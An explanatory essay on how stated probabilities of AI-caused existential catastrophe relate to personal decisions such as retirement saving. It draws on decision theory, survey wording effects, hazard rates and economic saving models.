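# How stated probabilities of existential catastrophe relate to long-term plans and actions

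## Why high stated risk and long-term planning seem to conflict

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that some people may survive. Some scientists, engineers and campaigners think one is likely, or at least quite possible, within a few decades, most often because of artificial intelligence (AI). A person's estimate of the probability is informally called their "p(doom)". Critics see a contradiction when people who give high estimates also save for old age and plan their children's education, as some may do. Similar expectations are also found well outside AI research. In a survey of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans, about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*.

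Nate Soares's approach to retirement saving appears to fit his forecast. Soares, a former Google engineer, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In October 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a podcast host had asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point." He also said that he does not save for retirement and had not contributed to his 401(k), a tax-advantaged workplace retirement account, for ten years.

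Soares's lack of retirement saving is less closely tied to his stated risk than it looks. He left Google in 2014 and could no longer pay into its retirement plan out of wages, so the idle account proves little. His broader statement that he does not save for retirement is better evidence, but that habit began around 2016, so an estimate he gave in 2026 cannot have started it. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, discuss the matter in *What does it do to your daily life*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither puts money into a 401(k), but they write that this "isn't very informative", because their investments and other outside factors would keep them comfortable even if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. They point instead to their work, noting that Soares left the technology industry for a third of his former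 salary.

*You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account of a computer science professor who told the audience at a festival panel that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct in ten years or so. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom allowed that this was fair enough, but guessed that the professor did not want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived. However, Bloom never learned whether the man saved, and a father who had stopped saving for his children's education might be just as reluctant to tell a stranger.

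### The argument from inaction to disbelief

Others have drawn Bloom's conclusion with less caution. The blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) complains that none of the people who expect AI to end the world "have actually changed their lives", and likens them to believers who profess a blissful afterlife but do not look forward to death. Soares's change of career is enough to refute the "none". The reasoning underneath deserves a more careful statement:

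1. A person who believed that catastrophe had probability *p* would do *A*.
2. This person does not do *A*.
3. So this person does not believe that catastrophe has probability *p*.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is a factual claim that someone can check, although Bloom did not manage to. Nearly all the disagreement is about the first. It is easy to miss how much that premise assumes, because critics tend to pick an *A* that seems obvious to them, such as to stop saving, borrow heavily, spend everything on pleasure, or work full-time on prevention. A person could have good reason to do one of these and not another. Soares works on prevention and does not save, but he has not taken out a giant loan.

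A lack of retirement savings doesn't show that someone expects extinction, either. Many people save nothing and have never thought about extinction.

### Credence, expected utility and implied probability

Judging the first premise requires an account of how beliefs and wants together lead to a choice. Decision theory supplies a standard one. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how good an outcome is from that person's point of view. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credence in each outcome. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

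A homeowner with $400,000 in total wealth, including a $300,000 house, can insure the house against fire for a year for $450. For simplicity, any fire destroys the whole house. If the homeowner cares only about the average amount of money, the policy is worth buying at any credence in a fire above 0.15%, because $450 is 0.15% of $300,000. But for most people, losing three quarters of what they own would hurt far more than a thousand times as much as losing a thousandth of that sum. One common way to model this is to treat utility as the logarithm of wealth, so that every halving of wealth does equal harm. The policy is then worth buying at any credence above about 0.08%.

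An implied probability is the probability that would make an observed choice the best one, given assumptions about what the person wants. In this example, buying the policy implies a credence of at least 0.15% under one assumption and at least 0.08% under the other. The choice therefore gives only a lower limit on the credence, and that limit depends on what we assume the person wants. If a mortgage lender requires the policy, buying it implies nothing about the buyer's credence.

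Suppose the homeowner states a 1% chance of fire this year but still declines the policy. The stated probability (the number a person gives when asked, or in public) is then well above the implied one. The homeowner might be dishonest or confused, but might also be selling the house next week, not have $450, expect the insurer to dispute any claim, or be glad if the house burned down.

Retirement saving works in a similar way. Let a dollar saved today, with its interest, be worth *r* times as much to the saver in old age as a dollar spent now, and suppose that a catastrophe would make it worthless. If *p* is the credence that catastrophe comes first, saving that dollar is the better choice when

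(1 − *p*) × *r* > 1, that is, when *p* < 1 − 1/*r*.

For someone who faces a destitute old age, *r* may be 10, and saving makes sense at any *p* below 90%. For someone already comfortable, *r* may be 1.25, and the limit drops to 20%. If Soares and Yudkowsky really are provided for whatever happens, their *r* could be 1 or less, and they would have no reason to save even at a *p* of zero. Their lack of contributions would then not be evidence of whether they believe their book.

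If the professor does save for retirement, his saving is harder to justify. At a 99% chance of catastrophe, a saved dollar has to be worth more than a hundred times as much to him, if he survives to use it, as a dollar spent now. The first few thousand dollars, which would keep him fed in old age, might be worth that much. The last few thousand in a comfortable academic pension almost certainly would not.

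### What the first premise assumes

Critics most often leave out the assumption about timing. The professor's forecast covered "ten years or so". If his children were teenagers, he would have to pay for their education within that period, so saving for it would make sense even if he were certain of extinction in year eleven. A forecaster may also be right about the event but wrong about when it will happen. *You can’t really bet on doom* describes a hypothetical person who expects collapse between 2028 and 2030 and arranges their finances around it, but lives through a boom in those years before the collapse comes in 2032.

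The premise also depends on an assumption about what the person wants. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong's readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and both people who replied leaned towards saving. One wrote that the fear of falling into a permanent underclass is a reason to stay out of it, not to save less. The other was being more careful with money than before, to get through whatever upheaval advanced AI might bring short of extinction. Two replies are a very small sample, but they show that alarm about AI can lead people to save more as well as less, depending on which bad outcome they have in mind. People also care about their reputations. *You can’t really bet on doom* includes a dialogue in which a campaigner tells a sceptic about cashing in a pension to pay for a farewell tour and a stocked bunker, and the sceptic backs away. Someone who needs to persuade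 officials or funders has a practical reason to live conventionally, whatever they expect to happen.

People's long-term plans also depend on the options open to them. As Soares and Yudkowsky note, no bank will make a thirty-year loan to someone who expects to be dead before it is repaid. In other cases, the ordinary option commits people to less than critics suppose. Savers can take money out of an American retirement account before old age, and a comment in *No one in my org puts money in their pension* lists several ways to do so, including moving a Roth account (one funded with money that has already been taxed) to withdraw the contributions. These accounts also shelter savings from bankruptcy and many means tests. Someone who expects the world to end in 2035 could therefore still find such an account the most convenient place for next year's money.

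Last, the premise depends on *A* accomplishing something. Emptying a pension does not make catastrophe less likely. At most it lets a person enjoy the money sooner, which is worth little to someone with no great use for extra spending. A change of career might slightly affect the risk, which is why Soares and Yudkowsky offer it as their evidence. It is better evidence than the 401(k), since it cost Soares two thirds of his salary, but it does not show exactly how likely he thinks catastrophe is either. Someone who put the risk at 5% and thought the problem neglected might have made the same move.

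### Three verdicts on a mismatch

When a person's plans do not seem to fit their stated probability, an observer can conclude that the plans are rational after all, that the person is failing to act on a real belief, or that the stated number is not the person's credence. Nothing needs to change in the first case, but the second calls for a change in behaviour and the third for a different number.

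The case for calling the plan rational rests on the outcomes in which people survive. One of Annapurna's respondents argued that even someone who puts the chance of dying within two years at 80% should prepare for surviving, since a survivor would have decades left to pay for. The point is close to obvious at lower probabilities. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (September 2026) asked whether to invest in a pension on those odds, and its summary line put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%. The risk is still relevant to the plan. A comment in *Rational retirement plans* sensibly argues that an early date for transformative AI is a reason to save less, though probably not to save nothing, since the technology might arrive and leave the world recognisable. This argument therefore supports a somewhat smaller pension much better than an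 unchanged one.

People can also sincerely hold a belief without being moved by it. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 50 years. He expects that most people would hold off on using it. Yet comparable claims about AI, such as the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, have caused no such reaction. Wiggins attributes this to the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it provokes. This explanation applies better to people who accept Hubinger's estimate than to the general public, who may simply not accept it. A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* had read several books on the dangers of AI and found it easy to treat them as intellectual exercises, separate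 from the writer's other beliefs. A friend's remark about perhaps not saving for retirement affected the writer more.

The remaining possibility is that the stated number does not match the speaker's actual credence. The speaker may be exaggerating for effect, repeating a figure common among colleagues, or mistaken about their own mind. The philosopher Levy, in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, holds that some reports of strange beliefs are insincere. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier described how behaviour can reveal such insincerity. An employee who has watched the boss shred documents keeps quiet out of fear, but people who announce that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 do not seem to worry that such a ruthless agency will come for them. The test works because a frightened person can easily stay safe by keeping quiet. Someone who expects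 AI to kill everybody has no equivalent precaution to take, so the lack of one is much weaker evidence about what that person believes.

A person may not have one settled probability to report or misreport. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, the speaker points to a large body of research in which the beliefs people report vary with how they are asked, and adds that these reports do not necessarily explain their decisions. A professor who says 99% to a laughing festival audience might write 60% on a confidential form, and it is not obvious which figure he should base his pension planning on.

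## What a stated probability of catastrophe refers to

A stated probability can guide a plan only if it specifies an event and a date, and public estimates of AI risk often lack one or the other. Evan Hubinger gave one of the clearest estimates. He leads the AI company Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

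The event here is extinction, since "it" refers to AI killing all humans, and the deadline is about September 2036. Hubinger attached no condition, so his figure is most naturally read as already allowing for the chance that progress stalls, governments step in or researchers solve the problem in time. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reported that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves. Maxwell also summarised the claim as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from Hubinger's post. If Hubinger had meant to include that condition, his overall figure would be lower, because proper safeguards might arrive. As GDN Online noted, he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. A regulator would need to know that, but a person could decide whether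 to pay into a pension without it.

Hubinger's "over 10%" is only a lower limit. By the rule in the previous section, if the risk of extinction before old age is just over 10%, saving a dollar makes sense only if it would be worth more than about 1.11 times as much to the saver in old age as it is now. At a 60% risk, it would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much. "Over 10%" covers both risks, but a comfortable professional might well keep saving at the first and stop at the second.

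The dates are also easy to mix up. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and gave no number, while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The Irish Times based its pension question on a "10% chance" of extinction by 2030, which looks like Hubinger's number combined with Coxon's date. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, Hubinger's 10% would come to about 4% by 2030.

### Extinction, loss of control and things going "really, really badly"

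Three better-known people have given figures close to Hubinger's: the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed them side by side.

| Speaker | Figure | Event, as Axios reported it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade |
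| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | no date |
| Musk | up to 20% | "the risk" | no date |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date |

Amodei's figure is the highest, but he may not be the most pessimistic of the four about extinction. Things could go really, really badly and still leave most people alive, for example under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, distinguished losing control from the deaths that could follow. He expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He wrote that "most people could die" in that event, which is short of extinction, and hewasn't giving a probability.

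These differences can reverse a saving decision. Take the comfortable saver from the previous section, whose saved dollar will be worth 1.25 times as much in old age if nothing terrible happens, and suppose this saver accepts a 25% chance of disaster before retirement. If every disaster is extinction, the saved dollar has an expected worth of 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.94, and is better spent. Now suppose that 10 of the 25 percentage points are extinction and the other 15 are a loss of control that the saver lives through. Let *s* be the worth of the saved dollar in that world. Saving is then the better choice when

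0.15 × *s* + 0.75 × 1.25 > 1, that is, when *s* is more than about 0.42.

So the saver should put the dollar away even if a loss of control would halve its value. It is hard to judge whether money would keep even that much. Savings might buy food and shelter in a world where human labour earns nothing, in which case *s* could be well above 1, or the systems in charge might not recognise human property at all. This uncertainty applies to a loss of control but not to extinction, after which *s* is zero.

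The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, gives some idea of how much the probabilities of the two kinds of event can differ. Its forecasters were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said that the experts put human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Roughly 14 of the experts' 20 percentage points, and 8 of the superforecasters' 9, therefore cover disasters that as many as nine tenths of the population might survive, and the survivors would still grow old.

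Existential catastrophe differs from extinction in that some people may survive it. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), set the superforecasters' 1% for extinction beside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe. These estimates are for different outcomes, so the nearly seventeenfold gap between them doesn't measure disagreement about the same risk. An "AI disaster" can be much smaller, and few people would change long-term plans such as a pension because of one. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%.

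### Dates and conditions

A long horizon makes a probability larger without making it more relevant to one person's life. The tournament's experts put AI-caused extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, in Hadshar's account. Nearly two thirds of the headline 3% falls after 2050, when many of today's savers will have spent most of their savings. (The forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT, and they are a poor guide to what experts think now.)

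Disagreements about risk can be largely about timing. In a later FRI project, 22 people who were either very worried about AI or sceptical of the danger each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 hardly converged, with the worried group at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and widened the event to include a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing, the answers were 40% and 30%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were concerned but disagreed strongly about the timing. The two groups might favour much the same long-run research, but their retirement plans should look quite different, since nearly all of the sceptics' 30% risk falls on people not yet born.

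Similar confusion arises when a stated probability is conditional. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Deciding whether to save for a pension also requires an estimate of how likely somebody is to build it in time to matter. Someone might put extinction at 80% if companies build superintelligence within ten years, think there is a 30% chance that they will, and see little danger otherwise. That person's probability of extinction within ten years is about 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. An observer who hears only the 80%, which sounds more striking in an interview, will expect far more drastic behaviour than the person's beliefs require.

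### A speaker's own model and other people's views

When people state a probability, they may be giving an estimate based only on their own reasoning or one adjusted for the views of people who disagree. Hinton has given both, saying that he personally thinks the risk is above 50% but arrives at 10–20% after taking into account the opinions of people he knows who think it is lower. Hubinger's "I personally think" may mean that he was not speaking for Anthropic, or that he had not adjusted for the views of others.

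A group that wants to pool its members' judgements needs the unadjusted numbers, because if members have already adjusted towards one another, pooling counts the same opinions several times. A person making their own plans should use the adjusted number, as long as the adjustment is sincere. If Hinton thinks that his colleagues' doubts are evidence, then his credence is 10–20% and he should plan on that. If he lowers the number only to sound moderate, his credence is still above 50%, and to justify saving, a dollar must be worth at least twice as much to him later as now, instead of the 1.11 to 1.25 times as much required at 10–20%.

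People who use such forecasts don't always need to settle which number is right. Karger advises them to try both and see whether the decision changes. His example was 0.3% and 3%. For a saver, a dollar would need to be worth 1.003 times as much in old age at the lower probability and 1.03 times as much at the higher one, a difference too small to change any ordinary pension decision.

### Percentages and odds

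All this assumes that a speaker would give the same number however the question was asked. To test this, Karger's team at FRI recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them the same probability questions as the tournament's forecasters. Answering in percentages, they gave 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The team then showed the same people a list of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, with their true probabilities, and asked for each risk again as a "1 in X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

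The team changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A follow-up suggests that the examples caused at least part of the difference. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, they found that several respondents were choosing whatever number was lowest. These respondents may have had no idea how rare such events are, or they may have been using the bottom of the scale to mean "very unlikely". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was not sure how to interpret their answers.

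People tend to think of percentages as running from 1 to 99. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and extinction but gave a figure of about 15% when pressed. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Many 5% and 10% figures probably mean little more than "I can't rule it out", which is compatible with a credence of 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000.

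Neither a 2% nor a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction gives a person more than a slight reason to change how much they save. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to fewer than 300.

FRI had not repeated the test on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024. People who have thought about the question for years, or who work with small probabilities daily, would presumably change their estimates less. Nobody knows how much less, but even a tenth of the public's shift on a logarithmic scale would cut an expert's 3% to under 1%.

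### The same question in different words

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers' opinions in 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Many headlines reported the median as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but the question also covers outcomes in which everybody lives.

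AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This is inconsistent with the 5% median for catastrophe from AI in general, because the first kind of catastrophe is included in the second and can't be more probable. Each group answered only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version limited the event to the next 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as the version with no time limit.

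Several researchers objected to the survey when the results came out. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, said he had declined to take part because many questions took an existential-risk perspective. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the question deserved at least one survey. The 5% is good evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it provides little evidence that any of them had worked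 out a probability. AI Impacts has since run another round. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that the 2024 results should be out soon.

Almost the same question produced a median ten times as high at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares about his book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most of the difference from the AI researchers surely comes from who attends such a talk, but the organisers had also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability. They also replaced free answers with seven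 ranges, five of which lay above 20%. The middle of the seven, labelled "roughly a coin flip", is a natural choice for someone with no idea. The lowest range covered everything from 1 in a million to 4%.

### Likely, but not the main worry

In October 2025, a YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans considered destruction by AI somewhat or very likely. In 2026, a University College London survey asked AI researchers to describe their main worry about the technology in their own words, and about 3% named existential risk. Campaigners could cite the first result as proof of widespread alarm, while sceptics could cite the second as proof that experts are not alarmed.

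The results don't conflict. One sample is the American public and the other is AI researchers, but even the same people could have given both results. YouGov raised the idea of destruction itself and asked respondents how likely it was. The London team asked respondents to name a worry themselves and counted only the one they put first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, like the median respondent to AI Impacts, may also think AI is nearly certain to cause widespread fraud and false news, and name that instead. The 3% is the share of researchers for whom extinction outranks all other dangers. It is neither a probability of extinction nor the share of researchers who think extinction possible.

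"Somewhat likely" also doesn't translate into a number. Some people may use it for 60% and others for Khan's optimistic 15%. Questions about priorities reveal even less about probability. In a July 2023 YouGov poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is reasonable whether the risk is 1% or 50%. So none of these polls gives a probability to compare with anyone's savings.

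### People who had no estimate until someone asked

Many respondents may not have had a probability in mind before they were asked. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked people for an economic forecast, such as next year's inflation, and immediately afterwards asked whether they had held even a rough expectation before the survey or had formed one on the spot. To check that the answers were meaningful, they also tried the question on extreme cases. Almost everyone reported an earlier expectation about whether their own life would eventually end, while few reported one about who would win this season's Malaysian Super League. People who said they already had an expectation also gave it faster.

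Among 3,017 American households, 60% already had an expectation about inflation before researchers asked, about half had one about unemployment or a recession, and only 30% had one about the central bank's main interest rate. Even among households that had recently traded shares or planned to, 33–40% had no expectation about stock returns until the researchers asked.

People who made up their forecast on the spot were easier to sway. In one experiment, the researchers mentioned in passing how an investment would grow with a return of either 2% or 20%, then asked British households what return they expected. The higher number raised forecasts by 4.9 percentage points among people without a previous expectation and by 2.6 points among the others. When respondents decided how much of £10,000 to put into shares, the link between the return they expected and the amount they invested was about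 80% stronger among people who already had an expectation. In another test, respondents were shown a pre-selected split between shares and a safe asset. The higher default raised the percentage they put into shares by 29 points among people without a previous expectation and by 15 points among the others.

The study dealt with economic expectations, but the public is unlikely to have firmer views on the probability of human extinction than on inflation, which people notice whenever they shop. A person who says "2%" to a pollster and changes nothing in their life is probably not ignoring a belief, since they had none an hour earlier and may have none a week later. Andre and colleagues also found that people without a previous expectation reacted more strongly to an expert forecast, and that more of the effect had worn off two or three days later. Thinking about this risk is Hubinger's job,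 so it is reasonable to expect his plans, unlike those of a randomly chosen respondent, to take account of his number.

### Do high estimates come from people selected for alarm?

Hubinger's job also gives sceptics a reason to doubt the number. People who find the arguments for AI catastrophe convincing are more likely to work on preventing it than people who find them weak. Even if the arguments were poor and most readers put the probability at 1%, a field made up of the few who put it at 30% would report 30%. This effect can then grow, because newcomers defer to colleagues who are already worried and researchers spend more time looking for new reasons for concern than for reasons to relax. Surveys may skew the results further if worried people are more likely to reply. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her invitation to take part in an AI Impacts survey, suggested to Scientific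 American that such polls favour people who are keen to have their voices heard.

The Harvard audience shows how strong this kind of selection can be. People who knew little about the subject arrived with estimates about as high as those of people who knew a lot, so choosing to attend, rather than knowledge, was apparently what set them apart from other groups. After roughly an hour, persuasion had raised the estimates of nine of the 15 people with little previous exposure, and none had lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

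Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who thought advanced AI likely to kill everyone might well refuse to build it, leaving the wider field of AI research to people who aren't worried. Kestin and Soares make this point about the AI Impacts respondents, though Soares is not a neutral party. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express fear in private. If so, some publicly stated probabilities are too low. The FRI project with 22 participants is also evidence against the idea that worried people have never met a good counterargument. By Karger's account, the worried participants understood the sceptics' case well after dozens of hours and still disagreed, and the sceptics understood theirs too.

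Selection can explain why a group's estimates are high, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. Volcanologists are unusually interested in eruptions, and that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Selection is a good reason for an outsider to treat the average estimate among AI safety researchers as higher than a fair-minded reader of the same arguments would give, but nobody has measured how large the correction should be. The correction matters for judging whether Hubinger's own life fits his forecast only if he accepts it. If the argument persuades him, he should lower his estimate. If he has considered it and still thinks extinction is more than 10% likely by 2036, his plans have to fit that probability, however he arrived at it.

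## How a risk of extinction should change saving

Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, but a 35-year-old may be thirty years away from drawing a pension. To decide how much to save, that person needs to estimate their chance of still being alive in thirty years, which means combining the ten-year estimate with an assumption about the risk in the second and third decades.

The first step is to turn the stated probability into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate λ never changes, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). A person who states a probability *p* of extinction within *T* years puts that chance at 1 − *p*, so

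λ = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10% over ten years, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, which gives a hazard rate of about 1.1% a year. A stated 50% gives 6.9% a year and a stated 90% gives 23%. The hazard rate climbs faster than the stated probability: 90% is nine times 10%, but its hazard rate is about 22 times as high. (Strictly, λ is a rate that applies at every moment. At 23%, the chance of extinction in any single year comes to 20.6%, while at the lower rates the two figures almost coincide.)

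| Stated probability over ten years | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 30 years if the hazard continues | Chance of surviving 30 years if the hazard ends after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% a year | 72.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 6.9% a year | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 23% a year | 0.1% | 10% |

The risk after the first decade can matter as much as the probability stated for that decade. Suppose two people are 30 years from their pensions. One puts the risk at 50% for the first decade and expects it to stay that high in each later decade. The other puts it at 90% for the first decade and expects no danger after that. By their own estimates, the first has a 12.5% chance of reaching the pension and the second has a 10% chance, so they should save about the same amount, although the second sounds far more alarmed.

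Neither assumption is obviously right. One person might expect the danger to pass because the first superintelligence will either kill everyone or be safe enough to stop later ones from doing so. Another might think that surviving to 2036 would only mean that progress had been slow and the danger still lay ahead. Uncertainty about the hazard also favours the last column. Suppose someone says 50% because they are evenly split between a theory that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within ten years and a theory that it poses no danger. If they are still alive in 2036, the first theory will have failed and they will have little left to fear. Their chance of reaching 2056 is therefore close to 50%, compared with 12.5% under a constant hazard.

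### The saving rule

Economists worked out how uncertain survival affects saving long before the current debate about AI. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, modeled people who do not know how long they will live. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, applied the same kind of model to people who might die in a nuclear war.

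In its simplest form, a person divides their money between spending now and spending later. Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of spending an amount *c*. Its marginal utility, *u*′(*c*), is the extra utility of one more dollar, which falls as *c* rises because an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. Let β stand for patience, with β = 1 for someone who cares equally about both periods. From here on, *r* is the interest rate between the two periods and *s* is the chance of surviving to the second. The person's expected utility is

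*u*(*c* now) + β · *s* · *u*(*c* later).

Spending one dollar less now costs *u*′(*c* now). With interest the dollar grows to 1 + *r*, and the person may not live to spend it, so the expected gain is β(1 + *r*) · *s* · *u*′(*c* later). As long as the gain is larger than the cost, the person should save more. Each further dollar raises the cost and lowers the gain, until the two are equal:

*u*′(*c* now) = β(1 + *r*) · *s* · *u*′(*c* later).

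The test in the first section applied to a single dollar and took as given how much more it would be worth in old age. Here the dollar's worth depends on how much the person has already saved, so the rule determines how much to save, not just whether to.

The rule also shows why a hazard rate acts like extra impatience. With a constant hazard rate λ, *s* over *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the person also discounts the future at a rate ρ per year, β is e^(−ρ*t*). *s* and β appear in the rule only as a product, which is e^(−(ρ + λ)*t*). Adding a hazard of 6.9% a year therefore has the same effect on saving as raising ρ by 6.9 percentage points.

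How much 6.9 points matters depends on how impatient people already are. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) note that macroeconomic models usually assume a discount rate of around 5% a year, while a review of laboratory and field experiments found an average of 33%. For someone who discounts at 5%, a hazard of 1.1% raises the rate modestly, while one of 23% raises it more than fivefold. For someone who discounts at 33%, even a hazard of 23% doesn't double the rate. Growiec and Prettner also point out that the rule uses the hazard a person believes in, regardless of the true danger.

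Unlike a hazard of extinction, a known date gives people no reason to be more impatient before it arrives, as Growiec and Prettner show. Someone certain of the date would spread their spending evenly over the remaining years and aim to have nothing left at the end, but they would still save in January for a holiday in August.

### Why insurance cancels ordinary death but not extinction

Ordinary death can also stop people from enjoying their savings, but an insurer can cancel its effect on the saving rule. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, Barro and Friedman (1977) set out a simple version of this result, which they also found in Yaari's work. Their example uses an annuity, a contract that pays only those who reach old age. If 100 people each put in $1,000, half of them die before it pays, and there is no interest, a fair insurer can pay each survivor $2,000. Each saver has half the chance of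 collecting but collects twice as much, so *s* drops out of the rule. Barro and Friedman concluded that an uncertain lifespan is no reason to spend early if people can buy such contracts at a fair price.

No annuity can do this for extinction. Either all 100 savers live and the insurer has only $1,000 for each of them, or all 100 die and nobody collects. The insurer could pay survivors more only if other people died and left money behind. Slemrod therefore assumed that nobody could insure against dying in a nuclear war.

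Heirs also make extinction different from an individual death. A parent who dies early may be content for the children to spend the savings, but extinction kills the children too. Slemrod's model therefore multiplies the value of a bequest by the chance of survival, as it does the value of the saver's own spending. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a family that cares equally about each generation, and whose births replace its deaths, can ignore individual deaths when it decides how much to save, but it must still take full account of the hazard of extinction.

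### Why a 90% risk can still leave substantial saving

Take a person with $100 to divide between two equal periods of life, with no interest, no impatience and no other income in old age. Suppose that marginal utility is *c*^(−γ), where γ, the risk aversion coefficient, measures how fast the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer. When γ is 1, as in the logarithmic example of the homeowner, halving someone's spending makes an extra dollar twice as valuable to them. When γ is 3, it makes the dollar eight times as valuable. The saving rule then becomes

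*c* later = *s*^(1/γ) × *c* now,

and the share of the $100 that the person saves is *s*^(1/γ) / (1 + *s*^(1/γ)).

| Chance of survival | Share saved if γ = 1 | Share saved if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% | 32% |

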